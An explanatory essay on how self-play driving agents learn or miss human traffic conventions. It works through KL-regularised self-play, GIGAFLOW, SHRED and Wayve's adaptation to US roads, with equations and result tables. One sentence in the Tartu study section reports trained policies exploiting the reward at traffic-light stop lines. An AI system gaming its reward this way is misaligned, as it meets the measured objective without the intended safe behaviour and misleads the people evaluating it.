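Merging differs from the driving game in the consequences of a mismatch. Suppose two cars reach the point where two lanes become one. If both go, each loses 100, and if both wait, each loses 10 because of the delay. If one goes and the other waits, the first loses nothing and the second loses 2. There are again two equilibria in which neither driver randomises, one for each order, and the drivers need a convention to choose between them. But each would rather go first, and only one of the two possible mismatches is a collision. A car that follows a foreign merging convention will often cause only a delay, so its designers may take longer to notice the problem than if it drove on the wrong side.

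Other conventions, such as following distance, have a range of equilibria instead of two. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) notes that agents trained with copies of themselves may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. At 20 metres a second, a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before braking, while an agent that chooses a new action every tenth of a second covers two. A ten-metre gap could therefore be safe in a line of such agents but not with a person driving the car behind, and self-play gives the agents no reason to leave more.

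### Penalising unusual driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's remedy is to train agents by self-play and penalise them for driving unlike people. It is a relative of OSP and works as follows:

1. The researchers take recordings of human driving. These contain positions but not steering or braking, so a program works out which action would have moved the car from each position to the next.
2. They train a cloned policy, τ, to predict these actions from the car's surroundings, and then freeze it.
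3. They train a new policy, π, by self-play from scratch. At every step, the agent pays a penalty that grows as its action probabilities depart from the clone's.

The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ D(τ ‖ π)], with the sum over all steps t,

where r is the reward for driving, γ is the discount factor and λ is the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

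D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | s) ln[τ(a | s) / π(a | s)], with the sum over all actions a.

If the clone keeps right with probability 0.95 in the driving game, D is 0 for an agent that does the same, 0.49 for one that keeps right with probability 0.5, and 2.65 for one that keeps right with probability 0.05.

Since the clone no longer changes, lowering D is the same as raising the average of ln π(a | s) over the clone's actions. This is OSP's imitation term with the clone's predictions in place of the recorded actions, so the penalty can apply in every situation that self-play reaches, including those that nobody recorded. In unrecorded situations, however, the clone's predictions are guesses, and bad guesses teach the agent to drive badly.

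The penalty's effect can be calculated for the driving game. Suppose c is 1, λ is 0.075, and two untrained drivers each start with a probability of one half of keeping right. The game favours neither side at that point, so the penalty tips them to the right. They settle at keeping right 99.6 per cent of the time, whereas the clone strays once in 20 meetings. The reward for avoiding collisions has removed most of the clone's mistakes. But if both drivers start below 0.42, the penalty is too weak to move them to the right, and they end up keeping right only about 9 per cent of the time. In this game, the method can therefore select the human convention if training starts near that threshold, as it does with an untrained policy, but it may not convert agents that already keep left.

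### The 2024 experiment

Cornelisse and Vinitsky used Nocturne, a two-dimensional simulator built on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a set of nine-second recordings of real traffic. They took 200 recordings, about 30 minutes in all, and cloned only the driving of the car that had made each one, because its position was recorded more accurately than those of the cars around it. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road, so a crash reduced an agent's reward only by preventing it from reaching its goal.

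They then tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. In one test, the same policy controlled every car. In the other, it controlled one car chosen at random, and the rest followed their recorded paths. The table gives the percentage of cars that collided with another vehicle, and the difference between the two tests in percentage points.

| Training method | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed humans | Difference |
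|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 14.11 | 14.40 | 0.29 |
| Self-play | 8.94 | 27.30 | 18.36 |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 6.40 | 14.65 | 8.25 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play collided three times as often with replayed people as with each other. Adding the penalty cut this difference by more than half. The cloned agent collided about equally often with both, but only because it drove badly with both. Among replayed humans, it reached its goal 44 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for self-play and 76 per cent for self-play with the penalty.

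The benefit was largest where cars had to coordinate. More than 70 per cent of the recorded paths crossed no other car's path, so most drives gave little evidence about conventions. On the training scenes, when a path crossed at least one other, ordinary self-play agents collided in 40 to 65 per cent of cases. Agents with the penalty collided only 5 to 8 percentage points more often than they did with copies of themselves, regardless of how many paths crossed. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and concluded that these agents kept more distance and anticipated the recorded drivers better.

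They also trained some agents directly among replayed humans instead of by self-play, and report that self-play worked better. Self-play agents were better at reaching goals, but they collided more often with replayed humans in new scenes. With the penalty, self-play agents collided 14.65 per cent of the time and agents trained among recordings 11.35 per cent. By practising against drivers who never change their behaviour, agents evidently learned something about those drivers that they did not learn from the penalty.

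### The 2026 experiment

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, by a larger team that includes Cornelisse and Vinitsky, repeats the test at a much greater scale. The new agents trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, compared with 140 million steps for the 2024 agents. Training took 15 hours on a single graphics card. The agents drove in the PufferDrive 2.0 simulator, in scenes from the same Waymo dataset. They earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and λ stayed at 0.075 throughout.

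The team varied the amount of human driving used to train the clone. For comparison, it also tested SMART, a model trained by imitation on the whole dataset. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. All figures are percentages from 10,000 scenes that were not used to train the agents.

| Training method | Human driving used | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed humans | Of these, agent at fault |
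|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Self-play | None | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut the agent's at-fault collisions to a third. The team measures the gap between the two tests using only at-fault collisions, and that gap shrank from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.2. The gap in all collisions did not narrow, going from 1.7 points to 1.8.

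The two measures differ because other cars ran into the human-like agents more often. Collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. One likely reason is that agents with the penalty spent about 1.7 times as long among replayed cars, which could not brake for them. They took 64 steps on average to finish a drive, compared with 38 for agents without the penalty. Real drivers might have braked, so the at-fault measure is probably the better guide to how the agents would fare among people, though it cannot show how people would react to them.

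The share of drives that reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road hardly changed, at 96.7 per cent without human data and 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes of it. With the human data, fewer collisions offset a rise in cars leaving the road, from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. But the remaining collisions were milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the agent's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent.

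The clone itself, trained on 30 minutes of data, completed only 37 per cent of its drives among replayed humans. The recording was too small to teach driving but large enough to guide agents that had learned to drive in a simulator, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic experiment. SMART's motion was the most human by a standard measure of realism, but the model collided more often with copies of itself than with replayed people. It had never practised with other learners, so its errors and those of its copies could add up.

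On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault rate with 30 minutes of data rose to 2.6 per cent, against 4.9 per cent for self-play alone. The team also used these scenes to test the agents among rule-based cars, which follow the centre of a lane and adjust their speed to the car ahead. The penalty made less difference in this test. The at-fault rate was 3.8 per cent without human data, 2.8 with 30 minutes and 3.6 with three hours, and the margins of error are nearly as large as these differences. One would expect this if agents learned from the data how people drive, rather than how to drive more safely in any traffic.

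Training on more scenes also reduced collisions, even without human demonstrations. Self-play agents trained on ten scenes hit replayed humans in 25.2 per cent of drives, compared with about 2 per cent for those trained on 50,000. So some of the large gap in 2024, when agents trained on 200 scenes, may have come from too little variety in training rather than from incompatible conventions.

Between these two experiments, *SPACeR* (2025) replaced the small clone with a large model of human traffic and used its predictions as a reward signal during self-play. That model was trained on all 500,000 Waymo recordings, 2,500 times as much driving as half an hour. The 2026 results suggest that an anchor can reduce at-fault collisions with much less training data.

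### Why neither experiment tests the side

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's self-play agents had a prior reason to prefer the right, because both experiments took every car's starting position and goal from the recordings. A car that was driving in the right-hand lane when the recording began started there in the simulator, and its goal was where the real car had finished, usually also in a right-hand lane. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that self-play agents have no prior reason to prefer either side, but this is true only in the driving game.

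The agent had to come within two metres of that goal. If the centres of two opposing lanes are 3.5 metres apart, a car in the middle of the wrong lane stays at least 3.5 metres from the goal and earns no reward. To use that lane and still reach the goal, the car would have to cross over at the start and cross back within the time limit, which was eight seconds in the 2024 experiment and 15 in the 2026 one. So staying on the right is the obvious policy even for an agent that has seen no demonstrations.

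The self-play agents without human data received this help too, so the comparison with them measures only finer conventions, such as speed, distance and when to give way. Their paths differed from the human ones mainly in timing. On average, the agents were 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded car along the route, and 2.4 metres to one side of its path. The team's videos suggest that the sideways error came from swerving around the replayed cars, though an error of that size could in principle include some driving in the wrong lane.

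The 30-minute figure also excludes some of the information taken from people. The starting positions and goals come from 50,000 nine-second recordings, a total of 125 hours of traffic, and each one shows where a driver thought it proper to be. This information is easy to collect because it requires no record of what the driver did in between.

Researchers who train and test an agent on one country's traffic also cannot tell whether it has come to value driving on the right for its own sake. Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid is crude, but it tests the choice of side more directly because its agents came from groups that had settled on different conventions. A realistic version could let cars start and finish on either side of a road without lane directions, and give the learner either half an hour of recorded traffic or its mirror image.

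### Self-play at a very large scale

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The same policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which used scenes from real recordings. In the benchmark built on Waymo data, the other cars followed recorded human paths and adjusted their speed by rule. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

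At first sight, this is a counterexample to the lesson of the driving game. One of the benchmarks, nuPlan, includes recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and from three American cities, where they drive on the right. Its scoring also checks whether a car drives in the proper direction. An agent that had never observed a human driver could not have known which side Singapore uses.

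It did not need to know, because the map supplied the answer. GIGAFLOW fixes the side in several ways:

- Each agent observes its angle relative to the direction of its lane. It also receives points along the surrounding lanes, marked with their headings.
- The reward includes a term for driving in the designated direction, and another for staying near the middle of the lane.
- Where possible, the simulator places each intermediate goal in a lane whose heading is within 60 degrees of the previous one. The oncoming lane differs by 180 degrees, so a route does not normally lead from a lane into the one beside it that runs the other way.

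In the driving game, a marked lane direction works like a signal that both drivers can see. Agents from two separate training runs will be compatible if they both follow the arrows, even though the arrows don't change the collision penalties. The reward for alignment acts like the surcharge d on one side. The researchers varied the weight of this reward between agents, and a few with a low weight drove against the traffic.

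The maps also explain how one policy could handle both kinds of country. GIGAFLOW trained on eight maps, which the researchers stretched, skewed and reflected at random. On a right-hand road that runs east and west, the eastbound lane is on the south side. Reflecting the map from north to south moves this lane to the north side but leaves it eastbound, so the road becomes left-hand. An agent trained on both versions has to learn to follow the direction of the lane, because always keeping right would fail on one of them. Following the lane's direction works in both Singapore and Boston.

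So the experiment shows that agents can learn a country's side without demonstrations if the map already contains it and the reward refers to the map. It does not show that self-play can discover the side without that information. GIGAFLOW differs here from the simulator of Pal and colleagues, whose cars chose their own position on the road and settled on an arbitrary side.

The results more seriously challenge the claim that agents need human data to learn the finer conventions. GIGAFLOW's designers prepared agents for unfamiliar partners by varying the partners they trained with. Every agent had its own random weights for collisions, comfort, red lights and other parts of the reward, and no agent could observe another's weights. Up to 5 per cent of agents sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked hard for no reason. An agent in such traffic cannot rely on any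 one convention about who gives way, and has to leave room for drivers who behave differently.

GIGAFLOW requires a good deal of design work. The 2026 team counts nine individually tuned reward terms in it and presents the team's own half hour of recordings as a replacement for that work. The recordings might also capture habits that no designer thought to include. But a policy trained to be wary of everyone may cope better with a population whose habits change.

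In long self-play simulations, GIGAFLOW's agents averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents, compared with roughly 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. But every car in those simulations ran the same policy, with its settings adjusted for safety. The result is weak evidence of compatibility with people, because agents that all drove on the wrong side could achieve it too.

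*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using GIGAFLOW's ideas and the PufferDrive simulator. In scenes built to test these skills, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without colliding. But they fell short of GIGAFLOW's results on two of the benchmarks it had used. The researchers list several likely causes, including too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation, disregard for stop signs, and a way of exploiting the reward at traffic-light stop lines.

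*SHRED* (2026) removes more human information than the Waymo-based experiments do. It trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together from computer-generated starting positions, with no recorded paths and no cloned policy. Generating the starting positions prevents recorded ones from revealing which side people drive on. But lane directions and goals can also reveal the side, so any simulator that contains them can still determine which side the agents use before training begins.

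### From Britain to the United States

A real car can get the side from its map, as GIGAFLOW's agents do, if somebody has entered lane directions there. Wayve, a London company that had tested its cars in Britain since 2018, says its system does not depend on high-definition maps. Its move to American roads in October 2024 is therefore closer to the newcomer's problem, although the company already knew which side the law required.

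Wayve's main published result is that its model adapted to the United States with 500 hours of additional American driving, collected over eight weeks. Autonomous Vehicle International reports the company's claim that performance was then "approaching UK-equivalent" in cities and on highways. Other accounts claim that it had reached the UK level. The caption of a Wayve chart in EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* claims parity with Britain, and UKTN (2025) wrote of equally successful performance. All of these claims rest on Wayve's own tests.

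The model learned more from the data than which side to drive on. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it learned American road signs, right turns on red, merging onto freeways and unprotected left turns. The Daily Upside added that it had also learned not to drive on the left. The side of the road affects which turns cross oncoming traffic: right turns in Britain and left turns in America. A British model that switched sides but still handled junctions as it did in Britain would give way to the wrong cars.

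The 500 hours are not a measure of how much data it takes to learn the side. A car that meets one oncoming vehicle a minute meets 30,000 in that time. If 5 per cent of drivers err, as assumed earlier, two are enough to make a newcomer with no prior opinion more than 99 per cent sure. Wayve's model did have a prior opinion, built up over years of British driving, and it also had to relearn how everything looks through a camera when traffic is reversed. Relearning this could take far more examples than choosing between two conventions, but a single figure for overall performance does not show how many of the hours went to each.

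EV Magazine says that Wayve began with a zero-shot test, running the model in the new country before training it on any data from there. Since its training favoured the left, a British model that kept right on its first American street would have to be responding to other cars, road markings or a route somebody had given it. If it kept left, it would have learned the side as a fixed habit. A test after 500 hours of American data would be less interesting for the side of the road, because both kinds of model might then drive the same way.

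In June 2025, Wayve (2025) reported that it had driven one model in 90 cities in 90 days, across Europe, North America and Asia, without retraining it or writing region-specific code. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in the company, says that the total later passed 500 cities, including some in Japan, which drives on the left. EVMagz reports that Wayve claims improvements of up to 275 per cent in Japan, 210 per cent in the United States and 150 per cent in Britain after further optimisation. Such percentages depend heavily on the starting point. A car that went from 4 to 15 kilometres between errors would have improved by 275 per cent, but it would still drive much worse than one that improved by 150 per cent, from 100 to 250 kilometres.

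"Zero-shot" also has a narrower meaning in the 500-city claim, where the investor's page defines it as driving without fine-tuning for the particular city. According to the page, the training data came from more than 70 countries. The model was therefore trained on driving on both sides of the road, and has to recognise which convention is in force rather than infer an unfamiliar one. A glimpse of oncoming traffic, or data identifying the country, would be enough.
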